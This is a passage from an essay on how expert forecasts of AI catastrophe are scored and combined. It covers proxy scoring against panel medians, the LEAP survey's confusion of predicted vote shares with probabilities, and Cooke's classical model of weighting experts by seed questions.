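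The result of proxy scoring can depend on which reference panel supplies the proxy. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' final median for an AI catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If an organiser used proxy scoring to choose between a forecaster who says 1% and another who says 10%, the first would score better against the skeptics' median and the second against the concerned group's. The organiser could not tell from either result which forecaster is closer to the truth.

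When forecasters are scored by how close they are to a panel's median, their scores depend on who was chosen for the panel, even if it is mixed. If the panel has 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the median will mostly reflect the superforecasters' views, and people who agree with them will score well. An organiser who then gives high scorers more weight counts the majority's opinion twice, once in the median and again in deciding whom to trust.

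In their 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues called intersubjective measures a "silver standard" and recommended trusting them only where they reduce random variation, reduce bias or predict real outcomes. They also proposed asking forecasters to predict each other's answers on questions that will eventually resolve, so that researchers can compare forecasters' intersubjective scores with their accuracy. The tournament's organisers could make one such comparison by checking whether the people with high intersubjective scores in 2022 were also the most accurate on the resolved questions about 2024 and 2025.

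### A forecast about the panel instead of the world

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys prominent experts every month or so, ran into a related problem when it asked about the speed of AI progress. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The organisers' report first described this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

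In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through how far apart the two can be. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. They should then give a 36% chance that the panel will choose "rapid":

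0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The organisers asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid". Suppose the same person expects 90% to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. The survey scored answers by squared error, which rewards stating the probability-weighted average of the two shares, again 36%. Scoring by absolute error would reward stating the more likely share, 20%. The same belief can therefore produce an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

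Inferring a person's own probability of rapid progress from the published 23% is just as uncertain. If they had the same expectations about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply a probability of only about 4%, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%. If they expected every panelist to judge correctly, it would imply a probability of 23%.

Many members probably did no such calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said publicly that he had misread it. Some answers may therefore be probabilities and others shares, and rewording the report cannot fix this.

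The organisers corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger gave the example of a panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's prediction of his colleagues' votes may still be useful, and researchers can score it. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism did not invalidate the rest of the report.

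titotal's proposed solution is to ask for both. Panelists would first give their own probability of rapid progress, then predict the panel's most common answer and how many members would agree with them in each case. The organisers could score the predictions about the panel, and readers would know what the experts believed about AI.

The answer to even a perfectly worded question about votes would depend on who votes. If members who expected slow progress lose interest and leave before 2030, the share choosing "rapid" could rise without any change in AI. People who forecast the vote correctly would deserve their scores, but part of their skill would be predicting who stays on the panel.

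### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to judge experts by their answers to "seed" questions rather than by other people's opinions. The analyst already knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Cooke described the method, usually called the classical model, in a 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*.

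The analyst asks each expert about ten or more quantities in their field. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These values create four ranges, and if the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

To measure how far the results depart from this pattern, let *s* be the share of true values that fell into a range and *p* the share that should have. The analyst calculates

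*D* = sum over the four ranges of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

With *N* questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here are two invented experts who each answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true values fell | Expert A | Expert B |
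|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest number | 1 | 3 |
| Between the lowest and middle numbers | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and highest numbers | 4 | 2 |
| Above the highest number | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |

Expert B was badly overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

When combining answers to the real question, the analyst weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Even if B's information score were three times A's, A would get about 150 times as much weight as B. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

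The analyst sets the weights to do well on the seed questions, so good results on the same questions prove little. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore used some seed questions to set the weights and the others to test them. When they used the same questions for both, weighting beat a simple average of the experts in 32 of 33 studies. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, weighting beat the average in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

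Weighting scored better than simple averaging mainly because it made the combined forecast more precise. The weighted forecasts' information score was about twice the simple average's, while their calibration score was only about 75% as high. That trade-off is good for someone who wants a narrow estimate of, say, the cost of repairing a dam, but less attractive for someone who worries about extreme outcomes and would rather have a range that is too wide than one that misses the truth.

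Cross-validation shows that success on some seed questions predicts success on others that the same analyst chose for the same experts, but not that it predicts success on the distant question the analyst cares about. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that this can rarely be tested directly. The closest evidence is the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues, which compared groups instead of individuals.

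Extinction also differs from the quantities in Cooke's method because its probability is so low. Ten seed questions about ordinary quantities can identify a forecaster whose ranges are much too narrow, but not one who says 3% when the truth is 0.38%. Ten seed questions about events that rare would help little more, because if none of the events happened, that outcome would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one (1.027 to the power of 10).

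The tournament's 38 resolved questions could serve as seed questions. Weighting participants by their accuracy on all 38 would probably change the combined estimates of long-run risk very little, because accuracy had almost no correlation with those estimates. Using fewer questions might change them more. The four AI measures would give more weight to the experts, who were much more worried about AI, while the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture would give more to the superforecasters. An analyst could therefore push the combined estimate of AI risk towards the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% by choosing which seed questions to ask.
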